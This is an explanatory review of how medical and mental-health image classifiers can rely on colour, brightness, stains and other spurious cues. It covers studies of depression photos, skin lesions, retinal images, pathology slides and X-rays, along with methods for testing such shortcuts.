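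The study had no healthy participants. Its models were trained to distinguish more depressed moments from less depressed ones, using the symptom score each person gave at the time as the label. A score above 334 out of 800 counted as "depressed", and about 67% of the 110,272 photos in the analysis had that label. Most participants had photos with both labels. These labels match photo to mood better than those in the Instagram depression study, which used one questionnaire to label several years of pictures.

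Nepal and colleagues divided the participants into five groups and always tested each model on people whose photos it had not been trained on. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, for which guessing scores 0.50. A random forest that used only the three-dimensional positions of points on the face scored 0.60. A neural network given the whole image, including the background and lighting, scored 0.61. A random forest that used only age, gender and time spent on the survey scored 0.52.

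The background and lighting therefore added little that these models could use. The comparison is imperfect because the two models were of different types and the whole image still contained the face. The neural network's score is also in doubt because it is inconsistent with the paper's reported Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.03. This coefficient measures agreement between predictions and labels, and guessing scores 0. With 67% of the photos labelled "depressed", a balanced accuracy of 0.61 would imply a coefficient of at least 0.2.

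Nepal and colleagues also used a vision-language model, which can answer written questions about a picture, to describe the photos. It classed 81% of them as well lit and 95% as taken indoors. White was the dominant colour in 68%, mostly because of walls and ceilings. Two people checked 1,500 of the images and found that the model's answers about lighting were right 89% of the time, its lowest accuracy on any question. The researchers did not test whether lighting or colour alone could predict depression.

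*In the Face of Depression*, an article from the researchers' university, Dartmouth, reports that the app is about 80% accurate. But the study's balanced accuracy was 0.61 and 67% of its photos were labelled "depressed", so ordinary accuracy could not be higher than about 75%. One of the researchers also says in the article that lighting and surroundings affect the app's predictions. Lighting may well affect them, since the neural network takes the whole image as input, but the study did not measure how much.

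Using only the face does not rule out shortcuts either. The positions of points on the face depend partly on how someone holds the phone. The random forest relied heavily on the right side of the face, and Nepal and colleagues suggest this may be because right-handed people hold the phone at an angle that shows more of that side. If people tend to answer the survey lying down when they feel worse, the forest could pick up their posture instead of their expression. Posture might be a useful cue for those people, but it could fail for someone who always answers in bed.

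### What newer models add

Vision-language models can distinguish a photo of a dim bedroom from one of a concert, which a program that only computes average brightness cannot do. In *Quantifying the human visual exposome with vision language models*, Rominger, Schwerdtfeger and colleagues (2026) asked 106 adults to photograph their surroundings up to seven times a day for a week and to rate their mood each time. Meta's LLaMA 4 then rated all 2,674 photos for greenery, plants, natural light and similar features.

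People reported slightly more positive feelings when their photos showed more greenery. Those whose photos showed more greenery on average also reported less chronic stress (a correlation of −0.21), and those with more natural light in their photos had a better average mood. These findings didn't involve a diagnosis of depression, but they fit the idea that low mood might darken people's photos by keeping them indoors. The researchers point out that people's surroundings could also affect their mood.

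To check the ratings, Rominger and colleagues compared them with participants' own impressions and with ratings from a second model, Qwen3 VL. The two models' ratings had a correlation of at least 0.83 for greenery but only 0.45 for natural light. The choice of model therefore matters most for natural light, which is also the feature most closely related to brightness. Agreement between the models does not show that they recognise content rather than colour, since both might rate a room with green walls as having more greenery than a room with white ones.

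Other recent systems use image networks as one part of a larger model, which makes the role of colour harder to see. *Vis-Dict* (Marvi, Keikha and Nadi, 2026) combined the text and pictures of up to 512 tweets per person and detected depression with an F1 of 0.945. For the many tweets without a picture, the system looks up each word, averages the features of training pictures that appeared with that word, and combines these averages into a substitute. Part of its visual information therefore comes from text, and the F1 score does not show how much the real pictures contribute.

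The way Marvi and colleagues pad their images could make a colour shortcut easier to learn. Their network needs square images, so they fill the empty space beside a rectangular picture with the picture's average colour. For a 4:3 photo, this padding takes up a quarter of the square. It shows the network the average colour directly, though the network may not use it.

### The studies side by side

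Lower saturation is the most common result in the table below, though the Brazilian students are an exception. The two studies with higher hue values both treated repeated photos or days from the same person as independent. In the only direct comparison of label types, the colour cues were clear with labels estimated from text and disappeared with survey scores. "Unclear" means the difference was not statistically significant, and a dash means the paper gives no direction for that cue.

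| Study | People or accounts | Label | Hue | Saturation | Brightness | Test users unseen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reece and Danforth | 166 on Instagram | Reported diagnosis and questionnaire | Higher | Lower | Lower | Not stated |
| Guntuku and colleagues, larger group | Up to 3,498 on Twitter | Depression estimated from tweets | – | Lower | Lower | Yes |
| Guntuku and colleagues, survey group | 560 on Twitter | Questionnaire | – | Unclear | Unclear | Yes |
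| Kim | 108 companies on Instagram | Neuroticism estimated from captions | – | Unclear | Higher | Yes |
| Mann and colleagues | 221 students on Instagram | Questionnaire | – | Higher (model weight) | – | Yes |
| Encinas-Monroy and colleagues | 35 on Instagram | Questionnaire | Higher | – | – | Not stated |
| Hänsel and colleagues | 68 on Instagram | Clinical diagnosis of schizophrenia spectrum disorder | Unclear | Lower | Unclear | No predictive model |
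| Nepal and colleagues | 177 with major depression | Symptom score at the time of the photo | – | – | – | Yes |

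## Where have colour and brightness misled models that read medical images?

The colour and brightness of a medical image depend on cameras, lamps, dyes, exposure settings and whatever lies next to the lesion. Any of these can differ between images of ill and healthy people. Medical images should still contain fewer misleading cues than Instagram posts, because clinicians take them for a medical purpose, nobody adds a filter, and the label often comes from a biopsy instead of a questionnaire.

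A cue can also be present in a collection of images without any diagnostic model using it. Researchers can show that it is present by measuring how well it predicts the label. To show that a model uses it, they need evidence about that model, such as whether its diagnosis changes when they change only the cue in an image. The clearest evidence of both kinds comes from skin photographs.

### Coloured patches beside harmless moles

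The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a public archive of mole photographs taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifier with its own light. Many developers train skin cancer models on this archive. In thousands of the images, a large coloured oval lies on the skin beside the mole. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) describes these patches as colour calibration charts and reports them in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of 2,506 malignant ones.

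Reimers, Penzel and colleagues report in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* (2021) that the patches come from a study of moles in children. So a patch mainly indicates which study a photo came from, which in this archive is enough to know that the mole is harmless.

Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretations are Useful*, trained VGG16, a convolutional network, on the archive. They measured its AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen ill case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The network's AUC was 0.93 on all the test images but 0.87 on those without patches.

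The gap is about what one would expect if the network scored every benign image with a patch below every malignant image. The malignant image would then win all comparisons with patch images and 87% of comparisons with other benign images:

0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 0.87 = 0.93

But a network could give the patch images low scores without using the patches. Rieger and colleagues trained another network on images without any patches, so it could not learn the cue. Its AUC was also 0.93 on all the test images, and 0.88 on those without patches. Children's moles may be easy to recognise as harmless. The high score on the full test set is therefore weak evidence of a shortcut.

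Nauta and colleagues got better evidence by editing the images. They trained the same type of network, then pasted patches into 361 photos of malignant lesions, leaving out any photo where the patch would overlap the lesion. The network flagged about 320 of the 361 lesions before the edit and 69 after it, a fall in sensitivity from 0.886 to 0.191. Filling the same areas with artificial skin did not cause such large drops, so the fall was not merely due to the patches covering something important.

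The reverse edit had a smaller effect. When the researchers used a second network to replace the patches in benign images with artificial skin, specificity fell from 0.999 to 0.788. The classifier still recognised most of these moles as benign, so it had learned to use more than the patches.

Nauta and colleagues trained a second classifier on images from which they had erased the coloured patches, so it could not have learned that patches accompany benign moles. Its sensitivity still fell from 0.839 to 0.512 when they pasted patches into malignant images. An unfamiliar coloured object can apparently lower the malignancy score by itself, so a learned shortcut may not explain all of the first classifier's much larger fall in sensitivity.

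### Purple ink around a mole

Doctors often mark a suspicious lesion with gentian violet, a purple surgical ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) measured the ink's effect on a melanoma model approved in Europe as a medical device and trained on more than 120,000 images.

The researchers photographed 130 lesions with and without ink on the surrounding skin. They then cropped the marked photos to show little except the lesion. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

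| Photo | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Harmless moles flagged (of 107) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 56% |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 28% |
| With ink, cropped | 23 | 3 | 88% |

The ink produced 41 extra false alarms among the same 107 moles. Each mole served as its own comparison, so differences between patients cannot explain the change. With ink, the model flagged one more melanoma, but it also flagged more than half of the harmless moles.

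The cropped photos gave fewer false alarms than the photos without ink, so other things around the moles may also have raised their scores. But cropping also makes a mole fill more of the picture, which could explain the difference. The researchers suggest that ink appeared mostly beside melanomas in the training images. This is plausible because doctors mark the lesions they intend to remove, but the experiment did not test it.

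Coloured patches lowered the melanoma score in the ISIC experiment, and purple ink raised it here, although neither has a medical meaning of its own.

### Outside and inside the lesion

Rulers are a similar cue. *CAMEO* (2026) explains that clinicians place rulers beside lesions that worry them, so rulers are more common in photos of melanoma. The paper also lists the tone of the healthy skin around a lesion and the dark corners that some dermatoscopes produce as cues. *ICON decomposition* (2026) found correlations of 0.18 between rulers and melanoma and 0.22 between red colouring and benign moles in a set of 25,331 ISIC images.

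These correlations are modest, but the surroundings as a whole can contain a lot of information. *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models* (2020) describes how Bissoto and colleagues trained networks on images with large black boxes over the lesions. The networks still performed surprisingly well. This is strong evidence that there are cues outside the lesion. It is weaker evidence that ordinary skin cancer models rely on them, because those models can also learn from the lesion itself.

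Reimers and colleagues tested which features were used by 23 skin-lesion classifiers, some of which were separate outputs of one system. They counted a feature as used if at least two of three statistical tests found that it still predicted a classifier's output among lesions with the same true diagnosis. By this measure, 22 classifiers used the coloured patches and 14 used the colour of the surrounding skin. Only six used the number of colours inside the lesion, which dermatologists consider when they assess a possible melanoma.

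Most of the classifiers used the colour of the patches, which was irrelevant, and ignored the lesion's colours, which could help. The contrast is slightly weaker than it looks, because only ten of the classifiers were meant to detect melanoma, and four of those used the lesion's colours. The patches also came from a study of children, so a classifier that seemed to use them could have been recognising children's skin instead. Nauta's experiment avoids this problem because pasting a patch onto an image doesn't change the patient.

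### When colour is the sign of disease

Dermatologists distinguish melanomas from harmless moles using the ABCD rule, a checklist that covers asymmetry, border, colour and dermoscopic structures. For colour, they count how many of six colours appear in the lesion: white, red, light brown, dark brown, blue-grey and black. A model that also counted these colours would be using a marker of melanoma.

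Colour matters even more in some other conditions. In jaundice, a pigment called bilirubin builds up in the body and turns the skin and the whites of the eyes yellow. A model that ignored colour would miss the main visible sign of jaundice. Inflammation reddens skin because more blood flows through it, although the redness is harder to see on dark skin.

The same colour can be valid evidence in one context and a shortcut in another. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) sorts the cues in ISIC images into valid and spurious ones. White and yellowish structures count as valid because they can indicate squamous cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. Vascular lesions, which are often red, are valid evidence for the dataset's "other" category. But the paper classes general redness of the skin as spurious, along with white reflections and blue or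 orange plasters.

Even a colour that is a real sign of disease can mislead a model if the camera records it badly. Yellow lighting can make healthy skin look jaundiced, so a jaundice model needs some way to tell yellow lighting from yellow skin.

### Pigment at the back of the eye

Photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, also contain both useful and misleading colours. The camera sends a flash through the pupil and records the light that comes back. Bleeding appears as dark red spots and fatty deposits as yellow ones, and both can be signs of diabetic eye disease. The background colour depends largely on pigment, which absorbs light, so eyes with more pigment produce darker, browner images.

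In *Association of Biomarker-Based Artificial Intelligence With Risk of Racial Bias in Retinal Images*, Coyner, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained a network on colour retinal photos from 245 premature babies whose parents had described them as Black or White. The network predicted the babies' race almost perfectly.

The researchers then reduced each photo to a grey map of its blood vessels, which removed the background colour. Networks could still predict race well, even after the researchers also removed differences in vessel brightness and width. The photos therefore contain cues to race besides the obvious one of background pigment.

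This experiment shows that the information is present, but not that a model trained to detect eye disease would use it. The risk of that would be more serious if the disease were more common in one group in the training data, or if doctors had labelled the groups' photos differently.

### Stains that identify a hospital

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A laboratory freezes the tissue or preserves it in formalin and wax, then slices it and adds two dyes. Haematoxylin turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin turns much of the rest pink. A scanner converts the finished slide into a digital image. The colours vary with the dye recipe, how long the tissue sits in the dyes and how the scanner is calibrated, so each hospital's slides tend to have a characteristic look.

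In *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021) trained networks on slides from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection of more than 20,000 slides from many hospitals, to identify the hospital that had submitted each one. Across six types of cancer, the average AUC ranged from 0.964 to 0.998. A model given clinical facts about the patients instead, such as age and tumour stage, averaged only 0.623. Hospitals were therefore recognisable mainly from how their slides looked rather than from the kinds of patients they treated.

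Images from different hospitals differed in texture as well as in average red, green and blue values. Standard methods for making stain colours more alike, including conversion to grey, left the average AUC above 0.85 for every cancer.

As with the pneumonia classifier, recognising the hospital can help a model because hospitals have different patients. Among the breast cancer patients, age, ancestry, hormone receptors and the share whose disease had progressed within three years all varied between hospitals. In an invented example, one hospital contributes 100 patients, 80 with African ancestry, and another contributes 400, 40 with African ancestry. All the other patients have European ancestry. A model that recognised only the hospital, and gave every patient from the first one a higher score for African ancestry, would have an AUC of 0.81 overall but would do no better than guessing within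 either hospital.

Howard and colleagues tested whether real models depended on the hospital. They trained networks to predict 58 features of patients and tumours, first with slides from the same hospitals in the training and test data, and then with each hospital's slides in only one of the two. Some of the AUCs fell sharply:

| Feature | Same hospitals in both | Hospitals kept apart |
|---|---|---|
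| Ancestry, breast cancer | 0.798 | 0.507 |
| Ancestry, colorectal cancer | 0.883 | 0.795 |
| *ALK* gene fusion, lung adenocarcinoma | 0.637 | 0.417 |
| Three-year survival without progression, head and neck cancer | 0.614 | 0.548 |
| Mucus-producing tumour type, colorectal cancer | 0.788 | 0.712 |

Of the 56 features that the networks could predict in the first test, 51 had a lower AUC in the second, and 20 were no longer detectable. The networks still performed well on most features that pathologists can see under a microscope, such as tumour grade, and on some gene mutations. The results for rare features are less certain, because a few patients can change the AUC considerably.

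The networks scored lower on images from hospitals that were not in their training data, which is evidence that they relied on features specific to the hospitals they were trained on. Colour may be one of those features, but hospitals also differ in their scanners, image compression and patients, and each of these could contribute to the drop.

In a smaller experiment, Howard and colleagues isolated the effect of the stain. They took breast cancer slides from one hospital and trained networks to pick out 23 target slides from a group of 69. When all 23 had an artificial staining defect, the networks identified them perfectly. The researchers also varied how many of the targets came from tumours without oestrogen receptors, a difference that is usually visible in the tissue. Without the defect, the targets were easier to identify when more of them came from such tumours. This relationship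 disappeared as more targets were given the defect. A change in stain can therefore affect a network more than a real biological difference does, at least in a small and deliberately extreme test.

### Newer pathology models and biological shortcuts

Many pathology systems now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on huge numbers of slides that developers can adapt to different tasks. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten such models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They compared how strongly each model grouped images by biology, such as cancer type, and by hospital. Biology had the greater influence in only one of the ten, and only slightly, so training on huge numbers of slides had not removed the hospital's influence.

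The study also found that when a model got the cancer type wrong, it tended to confuse the image with images of a different cancer from the same hospital. This is better evidence of a problem than the grouping alone, because it connects the look of a hospital's images to wrong answers. Newer foundation models may do better.

In a 2026 study, University of Warwick researchers found different kinds of shortcuts in models that predict biomarkers, such as mutations in the *BRAF* gene, from slides. They analysed more than 8,000 samples of breast, colorectal, lung and endometrial cancer, ecancer reports. *BRAF* mutations often occur together with microsatellite instability, a fault in DNA repair, so a model can predict the mutation from signs of the repair fault and go wrong in patients who have only one of the two.

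The models were much less accurate when the researchers tested them within more uniform groups, such as tumours that all had the repair fault. Overall, the models were right just over 80% of the time, compared with about 75% for predictions based only on tumour grade, which pathologists already record.

The repair fault is a real property of the tumour and affects how it looks, so this shortcut would remain even if the stain were perfectly standardised. Testing on slides from hospitals not used in training may not reveal it either, because the mutation and the repair fault can occur together at every hospital. In Howard's study, *BRAF* mutations in colorectal cancer remained detectable on slides from other hospitals. Recognising the hospital therefore can't be the whole explanation, but the result doesn't rule out the repair fault as a shortcut.

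### What the greys in an X-ray reveal

An X-ray image shows how much radiation passes through the body. Bone absorbs a lot and looks white, while the air in the lungs absorbs little and looks dark. Brightness also depends on the X-ray tube's voltage, the exposure and the software that processes the image.

Neural networks can predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, which radiologists are not known to be able to do. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* found that body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, so differences in weight are not enough to explain the networks' predictions.

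Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether a model could identify race from the shades of grey alone. For each of 298,827 images, they counted the pixels of each shade, which removed all shapes, including those of the ribs and lungs. Their best reported result was an AUC of 0.77 for distinguishing Black patients from everyone else.

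That figure may be a mistake, because the results table lists an accuracy of 68.5% and an AUC of 77.2% for this model, but almost the reverse for a neural network using the same data (an accuracy of 77.0% and an AUC of 68.4%). If the first model's two numbers were swapped, its AUC was about 0.69. Either value is well above chance, but far below the 0.99 that networks achieved with complete images from one of the hospital systems.

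Differences in exposure settings between hospitals and departments cannot fully explain why grey counts predict race. Burns and colleagues tested images from male inpatients aged 60 to 80, all taken with a single scanner model, one tube voltage and a narrow range of exposures. The grey counts still predicted race with an AUC of 0.67 to 0.69. Body build might be part of the explanation, since it affects how many light and dark pixels an image has. The researchers also say it is unclear whether networks that receive complete X-rays use the grey counts at all.

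Models may also use the appearance of bone as a shortcut. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023), a panel observed that the ribs and other bones in chest X-rays stood out more as a race classifier became more confident that the patient was Black. The panel linked this to higher bone density, but also warned that social and behavioural factors could confound such findings.

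The same study recorded the direction of the X-ray beam, which depends partly on whether a patient can stand. The beam entered through the back in 31.1% of images of Black patients and 24.1% of images of White patients. A model given only this direction would tell the two groups apart barely better than chance, with an AUC of about 0.535.

### From predicting race to missing disease

Diagnostic X-ray models can predict patients' race, gender and age with high accuracy, according to MIT's *Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*. The models therefore seem to contain this information, but a model that can predict race when trained to do so does not necessarily use race in a diagnosis.

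In *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024), Lotter found that technical factors in how staff take X-rays affected race predictions, and that correcting for these factors reduced underdiagnosis bias, the tendency to miss disease more often in some groups. If the correction changes whose disease a model misses, the model's diagnoses must have depended on those factors to some extent. This is much closer to evidence that a diagnostic model uses them than a race classifier's score is.

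*RadDiff* (2026) describes a similar problem in a vision transformer that missed disease more often in Asian than White patients. It attributes this gap to cues from the surroundings instead of anatomy, and concludes that non-biological factors largely explain why models can predict race from medical images. That broader conclusion calls for caution because, in the controlled test by Burns and colleagues, the signal remained when the scanner and settings were the same.

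Brown, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) point out in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* that patient characteristics may be causally linked with disease. Using them is therefore not always a mistake. Many lung and heart conditions, for example, become more common with age, and a doctor would take that into account. A model that uses signs of age may be using relevant information, or it may be relying on age so heavily that it misses disease in young patients.

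### Beer, beans and knees

Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling of Dartmouth Health deliberately chose labels with no plausible connection to the image. They trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether people abstained from beer or refried beans, using more than 25,000 images from a large American study of osteoarthritis, according to Medical Economics' *AI thinks it can tell whether you drink beer*.

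Sandner (2025), in *AI in medicine*, reports that the networks were right 63% of the time about beans and 73% about beer, and describes this as significantly better than guessing. These figures are hard to judge without the base rates.

Beer is unlikely to leave a visible sign in the knee, so the networks that predicted from knee X-rays whether patients drank it presumably relied on other differences between drinkers and abstainers. Networks could also identify from the X-rays which clinic had taken them and when the machine was made. Diets vary between the communities that clinics serve, so identifying the clinic could help predict who drank beer, as could identifying a patient's sex or age. Some of the cues may therefore have come from anatomy, such as bone size, rather than from brightness or equipment.

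If the same networks had predicted future knee pain with 73% accuracy, a research team might have believed the result and announced a new early sign of arthritis. Hill and his colleagues also tried to remove the misleading cues, with only marginal success. In Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, Hill explains that when they prevented a model from learning one cue, it learned another that it had not used before.

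## How can one find out whether a model relies on colour or brightness?

Most conditions that medical models predict, unlike beer drinking, could plausibly change an image, so a good score does not look suspicious. Developers therefore have to test for shortcuts deliberately. Methods for this exist, but most medical imaging studies don't use them. Vásquez-Venegas and colleagues analysed in detail 37 papers on detecting or reducing shortcut learning.

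The easiest test to run needs only the images and their labels. Other tests need access to the model's internals or a second model that can generate images.

### Train a model on colour statistics alone

A developer can reduce each image to a few numbers, such as the average and spread of red, green and blue, the average saturation and the share of grey pixels. The developer can train a simple classifier, such as a logistic regression, to predict the label from these numbers, keeping all of a person's images in either the training set or the test set. This **statistics-only baseline** cannot recognise a lesion or a face. If it scores nearly as well as the full model, either the dataset contains a shortcut or colour is a genuine marker of the condition, as it is in jaundice.

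The chest X-ray study of race used a baseline of this kind, predicting race from counts of grey shades alone. Those predictions were better than chance but much less accurate than predictions from complete images, so the networks given complete images must have used other cues too.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) built a dataset in which the strength of the shortcut is known. They took 15,000 photos of animals and 15,000 photos of vehicles, darkened half of the animal photos, lightened half of the vehicle photos and gave all the others the same medium lightness. They then trained convolutional networks to distinguish the animals from the vehicles.

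They did not report a statistics-only baseline, but its score follows from the design. Pick one animal photo and one vehicle photo at random. In three cases out of four their lightness differs, and the vehicle photo is always the lighter one. In the fourth case both have medium lightness, and the baseline has to guess. Its AUC is therefore

0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875

The networks' AUC on similar test photos was 0.97. Networks trained and tested on photos of equal lightness had to recognise the objects, and they reached 0.90. In this dataset, a program that can't recognise objects would do almost as well as one that can.

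If a baseline model scores well using only colour and brightness, a shortcut is available, but the full model may not use it. Two models can both be right 80% of the time by using different cues, and comparing their mistakes helps show whether they do. On 100 images, each would make 20 mistakes, and they would share about four of these if their errors were unrelated (0.2 × 0.2 × 100). If they share 15, they may well be using the same cue, although some images are hard for any model.

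A low baseline doesn't rule out a colour shortcut either. A white sticker that covers 1% of a photo and is 0.5 brighter than its surroundings raises the average brightness by only 0.005, but a network can easily find the sticker.

### Change the colour and nothing else

An **intervention test** shows whether a trained model responds to a cue. The developer edits the test images so that only the cue changes, and compares the model's predictions before and after.

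A hypothetical classifier estimates the probability that a photo comes from a depressed person and outputs "depressed" at 0.5 or above. Its developer darkens ten test photos by multiplying all their red, green and blue values by 0.75. This leaves hue and saturation unchanged, but would lower the brightness of an average photo in the Instagram depression study by about 0.14, or one standard deviation.

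| Photo | Label | Probability before | Probability after | Decision changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Depressed | 0.81 | 0.90 | No |
| 2 | Depressed | 0.66 | 0.79 | No |
| 3 | Depressed | 0.46 | 0.63 | Yes, now right |
| 4 | Depressed | 0.41 | 0.58 | Yes, now right |
| 5 | Depressed | 0.22 | 0.37 | No |
| 6 | Healthy | 0.62 | 0.76 | No |
| 7 | Healthy | 0.44 | 0.61 | Yes, now wrong |
| 8 | Healthy | 0.38 | 0.55 | Yes, now wrong |
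| 9 | Healthy | 0.19 | 0.33 | No |
| 10 | Healthy | 0.08 | 0.15 | No |

The edit changes four of the ten decisions, all to "depressed", and raises the probabilities by 0.14 on average. Accuracy stays at 60% because two of the changes correct mistakes and two introduce them, so a developer who compared only accuracy would miss the effect.

In the Instagram study's regression, the same edit would raise the probabilities by at most about two percentage points.

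Some of the clearest evidence of shortcut learning in medical imaging came from editing images, in the experiments with coloured patches and purple ink. But the patch experiment also showed that predictions can change simply because an edited image looks unlike anything in the training data.

Edited photos can look odd, and a model may react to that instead of to the brightness. Developers can reduce this problem by keeping edits within the range of real photos and by testing both darker and brighter versions. If a model treats darkness as a sign of depression, brightening the photos should lower the probability of depression it predicts. A model that reacts to odd-looking pictures might predict a higher probability for both versions.

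Some edits remove real evidence of the condition. Turning a photo of jaundiced skin grey should change a model's prediction, just as it would change a doctor's opinion. The test can also miss a shortcut when a model relies on two. If ill people's photos are both darker and smaller than healthy people's, the model may use image size to make the same decisions when only the brightness changes.

### Compare images that fit the shortcut with images that contradict it

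Unedited images can provide a similar test. If a model uses darkness as a sign of depression, it should do well on dark photos from depressed people and bright photos from healthy people, and badly on the opposite combinations. Brightness is convenient because a program can compute it, whereas someone has to look for rulers or chest tubes.

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* gives an extreme example in which sex is the cue. The researchers trained networks to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, on 10,000 chest X-rays. With only 50 exceptions, the patients with effusion were women and those without it were men. The researchers then tested the networks on equal numbers of men and women within each class. A ResNet-50 was right 66% of the time on average but only 26% of the time in its worst group, where guessing would give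 50%.

In the experiment with animals and vehicles, Clark and colleagues made lightness useless as a cue by darkening a quarter of the test photos in each class and lightening another quarter. The AUC of the networks trained with the shortcut fell from 0.97 to 0.64.

That is almost exactly the score of a network that ranks photos by lightness and considers the objects only to break ties. In the new test data, an animal photo and a vehicle photo have the same lightness in 37.5% of pairs. In the other 62.5%, lightness points to the right answer half of the time. When all the photos had equal lightness, the networks' AUC was 0.87. The expected score is therefore

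0.625 × 0.5 + 0.375 × 0.87 = 0.64

The same rule also predicts the original score (0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.87 = 0.97). The networks could recognise the objects fairly well, but they seem to have relied on lightness whenever it differed.

Outside a designed experiment, images with the cue usually differ from those without it in other ways too. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier network that detected collapsed lungs with an AUC of 0.94 in X-rays with chest drains and 0.77 in those without. The network may have used the drains, but patients with drains may also have had larger collapses, which are easier to see. The most informative groups are also often tiny, because when a cue closely tracks the condition, few images show one without the other.

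### Look for the cue inside the network

A neural network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. A **probe** is a small classifier trained to predict something from the numbers in one layer while the network stays fixed. If a probe can predict an image's brightness from a late layer, that layer still contains information about brightness.

A successful probe does not prove that the network uses this information. Suppose the last layer before the diagnosis contains two numbers, one for the lesion and one for brightness, and the network computes its output as

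3 × lesion + 0 × brightness

A probe can recover brightness perfectly from a network's activations even if changing the brightness would never affect the network's diagnosis. Networks often encode information they don't use, especially after pretraining on everyday photographs, where brightness, colour and texture can all be useful.

The effusion experiment shows that a probe may reveal little. A probe predicted patients' sex with an AUC of 0.92 from the heavily biased ResNet-50 and 0.91 from a ResNet-50 trained on balanced data, although the second network did much better in its worst group. A developer who looked only at the probes would think the two networks had the same problem.

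A failed probe is also weak evidence that the network lacks the information. Most probes are linear, meaning they can only compute a weighted sum of the network's internal values, so they can miss information stored in a more complicated form.

Combining several methods can reduce false alarms. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) built software that includes more than 20 ways of looking for shortcuts in a network's internal numbers, and benchmarked 13 of them. Three gave a false alarm every time on artificial data that contained no shortcut. The false alarms disappeared when the researchers required at least seven of twelve methods to agree. But only five methods detected a planted difference of 0.2 standard deviations between groups, so this rule would miss it.

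On real chest X-rays from one collection, six to eight of the 13 methods flagged patients' sex. When the three unreliable methods are excluded, three to five of the remaining ten did. Much of this agreement is about whether a network encodes sex, which it can do without using sex to make a diagnosis.

### Probing MedCLIP layer by layer

Probes can also predict the disease instead of the cue, to see at which layer a network becomes confident. Different kinds of shortcut may appear at different depths. In *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh planted two kinds in X-rays and skin photos. One was faint noise across the whole image, which imitated the effect of a scanner. The other was a small square, which imitated a hospital tag or a medical device. According to Pedersen and colleagues,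 the noise showed up in earlier layers and the square in later ones. A change in brightness also covers the whole image, so it might show up in earlier layers too.

Pedersen and colleagues looked for this pattern in MedCLIP, a model trained to match chest X-rays with medical text. They attached 17 probes to its image network, a ResNet-50. They trained the probes to detect collapsed lungs in two collections of X-rays, and also enlarged hearts in one of them. The final probes reached AUCs between 0.84 and 0.91. The researchers measured confidence as how far a predicted probability was from 0.5.

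In the first collection, confidence rose late, from the 13th of the network's 16 blocks. The researchers see this as consistent with the network relying on chest drains, which are small objects. But a network might also recognise a collapsed lung itself in its late layers. The confidence measure also doesn't distinguish the probe's confident correct predictions from its confident wrong ones.

The direct comparison of subgroups gave only a weak sign of a shortcut. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, against 0.839 overall. The drain labels limited what this comparison could detect. Of the test images with a collapsed lung, 63% were labelled as having a drain, but so were 46% of the images without a collapsed lung. Another network had produced the labels for the images without a collapsed lung, and when the researchers inspected five images, they found drains in three that it had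 labelled "no drain".

In the second collection, confidence about collapsed lungs rose early, at the third block. This resembles the pattern for noise and might come from differences between scanners. But one of the two scanner makes had only four test images with a collapsed lung, and its images also had a small, local cue, a letter "R" in the corner. For enlarged hearts, which were much more common, the curves for the two makes were similar and showed no clear sign of a shortcut. Pedersen and colleagues are cautious for these reasons. The study gives some reason to suspect that MedCLIP uses shortcuts, but it doesn't identify one.

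### Vary how strongly the network encodes the cue

If a network's errors depend on a cue, making the network encode more or less of that cue should change the errors. Brown and colleagues turned this idea into a method called **shortcut testing**. They studied age, which a model can use either legitimately or as a shortcut.

The researchers trained networks to detect pleural effusion and, through a second output, to estimate the patient's age. During training, the error in the age estimate could push the shared layers to encode more age information, or less if the sign of its gradient was reversed. They trained five networks at each of 25 settings, 125 in all.

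For each network, the researchers measured the error in a probe's age estimates and how steeply the rates of missed cases and false alarms changed with age. A negative correlation between the two is a sign of shortcut learning, because it means that networks that encoded age poorly, and so gave the probe larger errors, had rates that varied less with age.

The researchers repeated the experiment after removing some patients to strengthen or weaken the link between age and effusion, and also tested a model that recognises acne and other skin conditions. The correlations are rank correlations across networks.

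| Training data | Gap in average age between patients with and without the condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 |
| Effusion, link strengthened | 11.2 years | −0.67 |
| Effusion, link removed | About zero | 0.12 (not significant) |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 (not significant) |

The effusion results follow the expected order and provide further evidence against relying on probes. Among networks whose probes estimated age with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years, the performance gap per decade of age was about 1.6% for those trained on the balanced data and 47% for those trained with the strengthened link.

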